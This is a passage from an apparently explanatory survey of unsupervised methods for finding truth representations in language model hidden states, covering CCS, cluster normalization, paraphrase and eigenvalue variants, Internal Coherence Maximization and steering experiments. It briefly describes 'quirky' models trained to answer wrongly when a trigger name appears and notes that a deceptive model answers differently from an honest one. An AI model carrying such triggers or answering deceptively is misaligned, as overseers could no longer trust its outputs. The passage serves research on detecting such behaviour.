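The last of these experiments compared three prompts on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, without adding any distraction. One prompt was plain, one told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid myths, and one attributed the answers to a professor who had been given the same instructions. In Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with the other two, especially for the top principal component and k-means. The differences were less systematic in the other two models.

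Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge. But some of these questions have a different answer when read literally, so the instructions could change what the model computes. In that case the probe would be detecting a real change in the model. Either way, without labels nobody can tell which prompt gives the best probe.

Canavan and colleagues found similar problems in Llama 3.1 8B. They took pairs of solutions to math problems, one right and one wrong, and changed one of the two at random:

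| Change to one solution | Typical effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| A character agrees with it | Drop of more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | Within 5 points of the original |
| Past or future tense | Within 2 points of the original |

Most of the methods they tested gave these results, including CCS, the top principal component and several ways of prompting the model. They suggest that the character's agreement has the largest effect because it is the most prominent of the three properties. They also used claims by politicians and commentators from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a claim was factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the claim's political leaning better than its accuracy. The exception was a method that combined many principal components.

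A consistency-based method can also miss the property a user wants if that property is not prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tested its method on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. These labels were perfectly consistent, but the method did no better than guessing because the model did not associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem.

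### A probe that learned the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on plain statements and their negations, using LLaMA 30b and the facts about science and companies from their earlier tests. The loss was consistently low, but accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. Since they chose the better of the two signs, 50% was the lowest possible result. These are the figures for a probe with one hidden layer of 100 units:

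| Layer | Loss | Accuracy | Average score, affirmative | Average score, negated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |

At layers 56 and 60, the probe learned polarity. It gave nearly every affirmative sentence a score close to 1 and nearly every negated sentence a score close to 0. This is the simplest case of the first theorem, with h = 1 for every question. About half of the affirmative sentences were true, so the probe's accuracy was close to 50%.

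At layer 52, the probe instead divided the sentences by some property unrelated to truth. The confidence term was only 0.002, so nearly every pair must have contained a score close to 0. The averages therefore suggest that the probe put about 39% of the affirmative sentences on one side and the rest on the other.

Subtracting the averages mostly keeps a linear probe from learning polarity, because affirmative and negated sentences then have the same average position along every direction. Such a probe could reach average scores of 0.990 and 0.012 only if there were extreme outliers. A probe with a hidden layer can also use other differences between the two groups, such as how their hidden states spread out, which is probably how it learned polarity.

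The original CCS uses a linear probe, so the table overstates this risk. But Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results for the other methods they tried, and linear probes have the problem described earlier. The company data contained only 550 negations, few enough for a linear probe to fit almost any pattern.

### What "and" and "or" add

Negation is only one logical relation, so a test that included others could rule out more alternatives to truth. Canavan and colleagues mention richer consistency properties but did not test them. A counting argument shows how much such a test could achieve.

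Take n statements that are logically independent, meaning that no combination of truth values for them is contradictory. There are 2^n ways to call each one true or false. Each way determines the value of every compound built from them:

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same rules then give the values of longer sentences, such as "not (A and B)", with no limit on length. Every row is therefore a valuation and perfectly satisfies negation consistency and compositional consistency. Adding compounds to the test does not rule out any row. It only determines how the compounds must score given the values of A and B.

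If a test checks only negation, a probe can assign any values to A, B, "A and B" and "A or B", as long as their negations get the opposite values, which allows 16 possibilities. Checking composition as well rules out all but the 4 in the table. But those 4 include every combination of values for A and B, so the test can't show which simple statements are true.

When statements have related meanings, fewer combinations of true and false are consistent. The three rivers in the earlier example give three comparisons of length and eight ways to call them true or false. Two of the eight are impossible. One makes the Rhine longer than the Loire, the Loire longer than the Seine, and the Seine longer than the Rhine, and the other reverses all three comparisons. The remaining six match the six possible orders of the rivers. For ten rivers of different lengths, ruling out such cycles reduces about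 35 trillion possibilities to 3,628,800. Only one of these is the actual order, and identifying it requires information about the rivers in addition to consistency.

Related statements also show when a probe has learned polarity instead of truth. Such a probe labels every affirmative statement true, which creates no contradiction if the statements are independent, but "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" can't both be true.

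### Reversed truth and majority opinion

Composition does rule out a probe that reverses truth and falsehood everywhere. If A is true and B is false, such a probe scores A as 0 but "A and B" as 1, even though a conjunction can't be true when one of its parts is false. Burns and colleagues therefore proposed using conjunctions to determine which of a probe's two outputs means "true".

This probe fails the test only because it also reverses compound statements. Someone who is wrong about every simple statement but reasons correctly from these errors would pass.

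Majority opinion is another property that negation can't exclude but composition can. Imagine three people, each with consistent beliefs:

| | A | B | A and B | A or B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First person | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Second person | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Third person | rejects | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |

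The majority accepts A and accepts B but rejects "A and B". A probe that gave 1 to whatever most people believe would therefore fail the test for "and". It would pass the test for negation, because each person accepts exactly one of A and "not A", and with three people there can't be a tie.

However, this works only if the probe outputs the majority's verdict. If it instead output the share of people who accept each sentence, its scores would be 2/3 for A, 2/3 for B, 1/3 for "A and B" and 1 for "A or B". These fit the formula for "or", since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The same is true for any group of consistent people, because an average of valuations satisfies the laws of probability. The CCS loss would penalize these scores for lacking confidence, but it would barely penalize scores on questions where nearly everyone agrees. Even the majority's verdicts would pass unless the test data included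 statements on which opinions divide in a way that makes those verdicts inconsistent.

### Stories and other believers

Any complete and consistent story passes all of these tests. In a novel where Paris is in Germany, "Paris is not in Germany" is false, "Paris is in Germany and Rome is in Italy" is true, and all other compounds have the truth values that their parts require. A person with consistent opinions on every question in the test also passes, however mistaken those opinions are.

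Completeness matters because most novels don't settle questions such as whether the hero's grandmother could swim, so neither the statement nor its negation is true in the story. A probe for "true in this story" would then give both sentences low scores, which violates negation consistency. But there is no violation if the model fills in the missing fact or gives both sentences 0.5.

Farquhar and colleagues consider the beliefs of other agents the main obstacle for future methods. They expect capable models to simulate these beliefs, and the features that represent them would tend to be consistent as well. Stricter tests could help rule out features that represent real people's beliefs, which are often inconsistent, provided that the model reproduces the inconsistencies. But a model's own representation of truth may also be inconsistent in places, and a strict test could reject it in favor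 of a more consistent feature that represents something other than truth.

### "True and commonly believed"

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe might detect whether a sentence is "true and commonly believed" instead of whether it is true. If P(x) means that x is commonly believed, they point out that

$$\Pr(x \text{ and } P(x)) + \Pr(\text{not } x \text{ or not } P(x)) = 1.$$

The equation is correct for any property P, but it doesn't describe what happens when a probe for this property reads a contrast pair. The second term is the negation of the whole compound. A probe that reads "not x" would instead check whether "not x" is itself true and commonly believed. That leads to different sums:

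| Statement x | Which is true? | Is the true one commonly believed? | Score of x | Score of "not x" | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Earth orbits the Sun | x | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | not x | no (let us suppose) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The property "true and commonly believed" is a poor example of one that negation consistency can't distinguish from truth. In a pair made up of a sentence and its negation, the false sentence always scores 0, and the true one scores 1 only if it is commonly believed. The scores therefore sum to 1, as the test requires, exactly when the property agrees with truth on both sentences.

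The first theorem gives a way to make the example consistent under negation. A probe could apply one rule to affirmative sentences ("true and commonly believed") and another to negated ones ("true, or the opposite is not commonly believed"). Its scores for a sentence and its negation would then always sum to 1. But it would give "The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon" a score of 1 and "The Great Wall is invisible from the Moon" a score of 0, so it would fail a test of paraphrase invariance.

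In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein give three examples of properties other than belief that they take to be coherent. "True and easily verifiable" has the same weakness as "true and commonly believed". "Believed by most Westerners" passes the negation test if the majority has a view on each question, but it can fail the test for "and". Only "true at world w", where w is a way the world could be, passes every test, because it is a valuation. This one example is enough to support their conclusion that coherence alone can't identify belief. They expect that many properties other than belief would still pass if a wider range of compounds were tested, and the counting argument supports this.

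### A short list of candidates

The best reply on behalf of CCS, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns, is that what matters is how many consistent valuations a model encodes, not how many are possible. Training would not lead a language model to encode most of the 2^n assignments, since they are useless for predicting text. If the model encodes only a few, researchers could find them all and use other evidence to choose among them.

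Choosing from a short list takes little information. Each yes-or-no fact about the right candidate can halve the list, so ten well-chosen facts could be enough for about a thousand candidates. A question about a common misconception, for example, separates truth from popular opinion. The method would then require some labels, but far fewer than training a probe usually does.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list of candidates is short. Language models can represent very many features, and representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps them predict text from the internet. This argument shows that a model needs access to many points of view, but not that it applies all of them to every sentence. Working out Alice's opinion of a film would do little to help a model predict text that doesn't mention her. A given hidden state could therefore contain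 few candidates, even if the model can represent thousands of believers in total. The number would also change with the prompt, so researchers might have to repeat the search for each new kind of text.

Comparing answers question by question, as suggested for Roger's twenty probes, would also show how many candidates there are. The search would have to include probes that are consistent but inaccurate, since one of the candidates is what a mistaken person believes.

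Known answers can rule out candidates only when the candidates disagree about something humans know. Suppose a model encodes both its own views on history and those of a well-informed historian. The two sets of views might agree on every established fact and differ only on a disputed question, where a user would most want to tell them apart.

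## Changes made to consistency-based probing

CCS can learn to detect a stray word or Alice's opinion instead of truth, and different random starting points can lead to different probes. Since 2023, researchers have tried to fix CCS, mostly by changing the hidden states given to the probe or the training objective.

### Removing distractions before training

In the random-word experiment, CCS often learned the combination of the added word and the label before it. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) try to remove such combinations before training.

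Let ℓ be +1 for texts ending in "positive" and −1 for "negative", let w be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let t be +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. Suppose the hidden state is

$$h = \ell Y + wW + \ell w X + tG,$$

where X encodes the combination and G is the truth direction. CCS subtracts the average of all "positive" texts from each of them. In balanced data this average is just Y, because the other terms cancel. After the same step for "negative" texts, the two texts of a pair differ by 2wX + 2tG, with t taken from the "positive" text. If X is longer than G, the added word accounts for most of the variation between pairs. But if we average only the "positive" texts that end in "Banana", the average is Y + W + X, and subtracting it leaves only tG.

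This requires sorting the pairs by a distraction that nobody has identified. Laurito and colleagues do it in four steps:

1. Average the two hidden states of each pair.
2. Sort these averages into clusters, using an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Normalize the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster, by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation.
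4. Train CCS on the result, or find the top principal component of the differences within pairs.

The first step is meant to keep the clusters from forming around truth. The label and the truth value are opposite in the two texts, so they cancel, and the combination of word and label cancels too. Only wW remains. These are the accuracies on film reviews for Mistral 7B:

| Distraction | Method | Usual normalization | Cluster normalization | Labeled probe |
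| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word | Top principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Clustering didn't make the probes less sensitive to the prompt. On a set of true and false claims, CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% with one that attributed the answers to a careful professor. With clustering, the figures were 65% and 76%.

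The method also assumes that the pair averages contain no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues say that this seems to hold in practice, but it could fail. A model may represent a review as favorable before it reaches the label. Both texts in the pair would then contain this information, so it would remain in their average, and favorable reviews could form a separate cluster. "Positive" would be the right label for every review in that cluster, so subtracting the average would remove the truth signal entirely.

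Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalization on math problems in which a professor agrees with one of two solutions. It did not appreciably improve CCS or the top principal component. Math problems differ in many ways, so the clusters may have formed around something other than the professor's choice.

### Adding paraphrases

CCS compares a statement with its negation but never with a rewording. A team at EleutherAI, a research group, and elsewhere added paraphrases in a method called VINC-S. It uses several wordings of each statement and each negation, and scores a direction by a weighted sum of four quantities:

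- the variance between statements, after averaging over the wordings of each one
- invariance, which falls as the wordings of one statement spread apart
- negative covariance, which is high when statements and their negations lie on opposite sides
- supervision, an optional term for the distance between the average true and average false example.

A single matrix A can combine all four, so that the score of a direction w of length 1 is wᵀAw. An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only rescales, and its *eigenvalue* is the scaling factor. The direction with the highest score is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue. A computer can find it directly, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. The eigenvector's sign is still arbitrary, and EleutherAI used labeled examples to choose it.

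For the test, EleutherAI used models from Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, which make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. The researchers trained probes on prompts containing "Alice", where the models answer truthfully, and tested them on harder questions in "Bob" prompts. These are average AUROCs over all layers for one way of writing the paraphrases:

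| Terms used | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Best settings (variance included, negation left out) | 0.648 |
| Supervision only | 0.63 |
| Variance and negation equally (top principal component) | 0.611 |

EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". Paraphrase invariance helped slightly at best, and the negation term made results worse. Every probe in the test still answered questions by comparing the scores of two opposite texts, so the result doesn't show that negation is useless. The probes also read a token position that the models' special training had not covered, which may have weakened all the methods.

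### What eigenvalues reveal

Schouten and Bloem had found that the consistency term alone favors directions along which hidden states barely vary. They therefore propose measuring consistency relative to variation. As before, a and b are the positions of a pair's two texts along some direction. The pair is perfectly consistent if b = −a, so that a + b = 0. They compare the sum with the separate positions in two ways:

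$$\text{difference: } a^2 + b^2 - (a+b)^2 = -2ab, \qquad \text{ratio: } \frac{(a+b)^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

The difference version looks for a high average, while the ratio version divides the average of the top by the average of the bottom and looks for a low result. Some invented pairs show how they compare with the consistency term in CCS:

| a | b | CCS consistency term | Difference (higher is better) | Ratio (lower is better) |
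| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.022 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.580 | −8 | 2 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0025 | −0.02 | 2 |

The CCS term is lower in the last row, where both texts lie on the same side, than in the second row, where they lie on opposite sides. Both new measures correct this. They differ on the fourth row because the ratio does not depend on how far apart the texts are.

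Both versions become eigenvalue problems. For the difference version with N pairs, the matrix is

$$M = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ {h_i^-}^{\top} + h_i^- {h_i^+}^{\top}\right).$$

For a direction θ of length 1, θᵀMθ is the average of −2ab. Suppose there are two pairs: (2, 1) with (−2, 1), and (−2, −1) with (2, −1). The first entry reverses within each pair, as truth should, and the second is the same in both texts, as a topic would be. M then has 8 and −2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 8 for the first entry and −2 for the second. A direction with a positive eigenvalue tends to reverse within pairs, while one with a negative eigenvalue reflects something the two texts share.

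This method returns a list of directions ordered by eigenvalue, whereas CCS returns only one direction. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the contrast pairs isolate a single feature. Schouten and Bloem found this pattern for Amazon reviews. On other datasets, they found several eigenvalues of similar size, and these were the datasets where CCS depended most on its starting point.

One such dataset is COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event. Its two largest eigenvalues both stand out from the rest. The researchers read the examples at the extremes of the first direction and found that it tracks sentiment. For instance, after "The host served dinner to his guests", the continuation "His guests went hungry" lies toward one end and "His guests were gracious" toward the other. The second direction gives the right answer 70% of the time, slightly more than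 the best of 30 CCS runs.

The eigenvalues don't show which feature is truth. In the random-word experiment, the combination of "Banana" and the label could also produce one large eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue also corresponds to a direction, which may not match a single property. If truth and sentiment both reverse within pairs, so does any weighted sum of the two, and if their eigenvalues are equal, the method gives no basis for choosing truth over a mixture. The list of eigenvalues can still narrow the search for candidates, which researchers can then tell apart by using labels or reading examples.

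The table gives accuracies for Llama 2 7B, with the token that the probe reads in brackets:

| Dataset | CCS, worst to best of 30 starts | CCS, median | Difference version | Ratio version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities (period) | 98–99% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Comparisons (period) | 92% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Science questions (period) | 48–94% | 93% | 89% | 90% |
| Picture descriptions (answer) | 49–90% | 86% | 82% | 73% |
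| COPA (answer) | 51–68% | 55% | 53% | 52% |

Both versions work on cities and comparisons, where the top principal component had close to chance accuracy. They do better than the worst CCS runs, but worse than a typical run on science questions and picture descriptions. Their advantage over CCS is therefore in reliability and diagnosis, not accuracy.

Schouten and Bloem also applied the difference version to four statements about each city at once, which named the right or the wrong country in affirmative or negated form. This produced three directions at right angles to each other. The strongest separates true from false statements, the second separates statements by whether their unnegated claim is true, and the third separates affirmative from negated statements. The first two match Bürger and colleagues' G and P. Their order suggests that G is longer than P at this layer, although Bao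 and colleagues found no successful transfer to negated statements in the same model. The two studies may have probed different layers.

### Harmful and safe statements

CCS pairs a question with "Yes" and "No", but the question itself stays the same. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, test whether a probe's scores also fit together when the statement is reversed. They take a safe statement and a harmful counterpart, add "Yes" or "No" to each, and train an ordinary CCS probe on the resulting texts. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the scores of the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and u⁺ and u⁻ for those of the harmful one. The researchers define

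$$\text{polar consistency} = \pm\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s^+ - u^-)^2 + (s^- - u^+)^2\right]$$

$$\text{contradiction index} = s^+u^+ + s^-u^-.$$

Agreeing with the safe statement should match rejecting the harmful one, so the ideal polar consistency is 0, despite the name. It is negative if the "Yes" scores and the "No" scores favor different statements. The contradiction index is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Here are some invented scores:

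| s⁺ | s⁻ | u⁺ | u⁻ | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores in the second row are as good as those in the first, even though the harmful statement is favored. In the last row, no statement is affirmed, yet the scores on both measures are perfect. Mohammad and Hasan found the same weakness in their violation score. The researchers also report accuracy.

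The tests covered 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. One dataset has 622 sentence pairs, some negated and some reworded, and another has 625 pairs that differ only by a negation. A control version of the second replaces "not" with the meaningless marker "ttt". In the larger models, results on the two main datasets were similar, differing on average by 0.030 in polar consistency and 0.073 in the contradiction index. Replacing "not" with "ttt" changed the measures by 0.274 and 0.322. The probes were therefore responding to something about "not" rather than just to an extra word in one of the sentences.

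The results are still far from the ideal. In the larger models, the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy in only 28% of layers. Those layers had a median contradiction index of 0.41, which corresponds to scores of about 0.71 and 0.29. This is not much better than the index of 0.5 for a probe that scores everything 0.5.

The study doesn't show that the probes detect truth. In one of its pairs, "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead", the safe statement is true and the harmful one is false, so a probe for truth and a probe for offensiveness would agree. Distinguishing the two probes requires inoffensive falsehoods, such as "Half of all heads of government are women", and unflattering truths, such as "Some teachers are incompetent". The reworded pairs are also often opposites rather than strict negations, which means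 both statements can be false and rejecting both need not be an error. Post-trained models had higher accuracy and a lower contradiction index, but this could be because they represent truth better or because they learned which statements to endorse.

### Labels that predict one another

Since any yes-or-no property can satisfy negation consistency, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* adds a second requirement. In its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the model should be able to predict each label from all the others. ICM doesn't read hidden states. It searches for a set of labels y for the examples x that maximizes

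$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labeled examples}) - \text{number of contradictions},$$

where P is the model's own probability for the label and α sets the balance between the two parts.

Suppose the examples are solutions to math problems, and the labels say which are correct. A model given the other labeled examples can detect the pattern and might assign each label a probability of 0.9. Coin-flip labels have no pattern, so the probability stays near 0.5. For 100 labels, the natural log probabilities sum to about −10.5 for the correct labels and −69.3 for the coin-flip labels, so the correct labels score higher. Labeling every solution "True" also makes the labels easy to predict, but it creates contradictions, since two different answers to one problem can't both be right.

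The search works as follows:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model considers most probable given the others.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, try the consistent combinations for the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it only sometimes, and less often for larger drops and later in the search.

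The third step is needed because the researchers start with α = 50. At that value, raising the probability of one label from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 29 points to U, while a contradiction subtracts only one or two. The paper reports that maximizing U without this step leaves many contradictions.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on the labels. The table gives test accuracies for Llama 3.1, with the earlier CCS figures for comparison:

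| Task | ICM | Training on human or correct labels | CCS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this math solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

People judged the blog posts with only 60% accuracy. The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with a variant of ICM. On average, its responses scored as well as those of an assistant trained on human labels. They scored higher on chat and safety but lower on math and coding.

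Unlike CCS, ICM doesn't need a separate step to decide which label means true, because its labels are the words "True" and "False", whose meaning is already encoded in the model. Logical consistency has a smaller role than in CCS, and the researchers consider mutual predictability more important. Leaving out logical consistency made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but when the task was to judge responses, the search nearly always gave every example the same label without it.

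*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why ICM and related methods work. It treats them as searches for the behavior with the highest joint probability under the pretrained model, and argues that this model is the best available guide because it approximates the source of the data so well. But human-written text also contains coherent sets of mistaken beliefs, and a model could predict those as easily as true ones.

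In a follow-up, *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had trouble reproducing the results. When they ran the published code on the task of comparing responses, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before all 256 examples had labels. For math solutions and for comparing responses, simpler methods, such as removing contradictions from the model's first answers and fine-tuning on the rest, did nearly as well as using correct labels.

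They also found that the contradiction check on TruthfulQA leaks information about the true labels. The check decides whether two answers are compatible based on whether their true labels match, so one obviously false answer can reveal the labels of others. The 91% figure may therefore be too high. A probe inspired by mutual predictability did about as well as CCS, which suggests that mutual predictability adds little when applied to hidden states.

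### Harder datasets

Most of these results come from favorable data, in which truth is prominent, about half the labels are "true", and every question has an answer. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lack these properties and tested two ideas for handling such data.

One change trains a probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions plus an ordinary supervised loss on simple, labeled "larger than" statements. The hard data is meant to bring out its prominent concepts, and the labels are meant to exclude those other than truth. The other change combines many predictors, in case at least one tracks truth. These combinations used 128 or 256 random probes or principal components, weighted either by their agreement with the rest or by their accuracy on the easy statements.

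Both ideas helped only in some cases. A combination of principal components, the method mentioned earlier that classified politicians' claims more by accuracy than by political leaning, failed on comments from a news site. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the method's answers matched whether the comment was toxic at least about as well as they matched whether it was explicit. Only bootstrapped prompting, which feeds a model's own answers back to it as examples, avoided this error, but it had failed on the politicians' claims.

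For unbalanced data, the researchers used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which download and run malware. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no method trained on them had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B, but 0.67 in the 8B version. However, 58% of the safe sequences and none of the malicious ones included a command written by a weaker model. A probe could have picked up this difference in authorship, so even these figures should be treated with caution.

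For questions without settled answers, they used the mix of math solutions and political claims described earlier, and measured

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(\text{math scores})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{all scores})}.$$

This is 50% if the two kinds of statement have the same distribution of scores, and close to 100% if the political scores cluster in the middle of the math scores. Every method without labels for the task stayed below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math. CCS mainly separated math from politics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, reports that bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct.

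The tests didn't include fine-tuning, so they don't show how the full ICM procedure would do.

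## Evidence beyond consistency that a model represents truth

A consistent story and a consistent set of mistaken beliefs both pass every logical test, so showing that a model represents truth requires other evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein treat a representation as belief-like to the degree that it meets four standards: coherence, accuracy, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. Coherence covers the logical requirements discussed so far.

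### What the other three standards add

Accuracy means that a probe is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. This rules out a probe that tracks a consistent fiction, such as a novel in which Paris is in Germany. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs would help explain why models perform so well. They considered requiring only beliefs that are reasonable given the training text, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a reader of most of the internet ought to accept. The questions should also be easy, just as someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language starts with simple topics, such as whether it is raining, before moving on to harder ones, such as monetary policy.

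Accuracy alone is too weak to show that a model represents truth, because researchers can only label settled questions. They can't put "Humans have free will" in a test set, though people would most like to know a model's view on such questions. On settled questions, many other properties coincide with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven, including "true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia" and "accepted by the scientific community". Coherence helps because it applies to unsettled questions too.

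Uniformity means that the same way of reading the hidden states works across subjects such as cities, numbers and job applicants. A direction that reversed from one subject to another would not be uniform. Without uniformity, a probe's good results on labeled subjects give no reason to trust it on unlabeled ones. But a direction that tracked how probable a text is could be just as uniform as one that tracked truth. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic standard because it depends on the available methods. For example, if researchers had a rule for finding verdicts on compound sentences in later layers, a representation spread over several layers could still count as uniform.

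Use means that the model relies on the representation to produce text, as a believer relies on beliefs. Information that the model computes but doesn't use could meet the other standards. Use isn't sufficient either, because many other features influence what a model writes.

### The unreliable uncle

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate why a system must use a representation for it to count as a belief. They imagine a forecaster who reverses every stock tip from an uncle who is systematically wrong. If the uncle gives a 0.8 chance that a share will rise and 0.2 that it won't, the forecaster announces 0.2 and 0.8. These forecasts are accurate, add up to 1, and draw only on information from the uncle. They still aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to the original tips.

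A probe is trained to match labels, so it can succeed without reflecting how the model uses the information. For a linear probe, an intervention can reveal this. If researchers push a hidden state toward the probe's "true" side and the model then acts as if the statement were false, the probe has found the right line but has its true and false ends reversed.

This check requires some idea of the model's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs but give different answers.

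The uncle example draws on three conditions from *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023). A pattern of hidden states represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding was concerned with properties such as parts of speech. Suppose BERT wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if something in BERT represents the word's part of speech and can misrepresent it.

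Harding proposes an intervention called *ablate* to test whether a model uses information. Removing information that the model uses should make it do worse. A second intervention, *correct*, tests for misrepresentation. If a wrong representation caused an error, correcting the representation should remove the error.

Herrmann and Levinstein consider the third condition redundant, because anything that represents truth could assign a claim the wrong truth value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves it out of its criteria. It is still valuable as a test, because the results of a probe for the model's beliefs and a probe for the facts can differ only when the model is wrong.

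### Making a model call a false statement true

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark tested in two steps whether a model uses a representation of truth. They first looked for the hidden states that affect the model's answer. Their prompt contained two statements about cities, each labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request for its label. They ran Llama 2 13B on this prompt and on a copy with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They then copied single hidden states from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far the answer moved toward TRUE.

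Three groups of hidden states had an effect. The first was at the name of the city and probably encoded which city it was. The second was at the end of the prompt and already contained the answer. The third was at the statement's last word and the period after it, where the model could judge whether the whole statement was true.

The second step was to shift the states in this third group along a probe's direction. The researchers set the length of the shift so that, as measured by the probe, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. They tested it on Spanish–English translations, a subject on which none of the probes had been trained. Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The effect of pushing false statements toward "true" is

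$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}.$$

If D averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.4, the effect is 0.8/1.0 = 0.8. An effect of 0 means the shift left that average unchanged, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The researchers also subtracted the shift from true statements and measured the effect the same way.

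| Probe's training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
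| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The best direction almost completely reversed the 13B model's answers. Adding negations to the training data strengthened this effect, just as it had improved accuracy. But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones cut the mass-mean probe's effect on switching the 13B model's answers from false to true from 0.71 to 0.26, even though it made the probes more accurate at classifying translations. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

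### Why an accurate probe can be a poor lever

The three kinds of probe trained on true and false statements classified the translations about equally well, but in the 13B model, intervening with the mass-mean direction was up to six times as effective as intervening with the logistic regression direction. The mass-mean direction also worked better in Schouten and colleagues' intervention on premises, although logistic regression was the more accurate probe there.

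Marks and Tegmark's explanation is that logistic regression avoids other features that overlap with truth. Suppose hidden states have two entries. Truth adds (1, 0) for a true statement and (−1, 0) for a false one, and some unrelated feature adds (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The four possible states are:

| | Unrelated feature present | Unrelated feature absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
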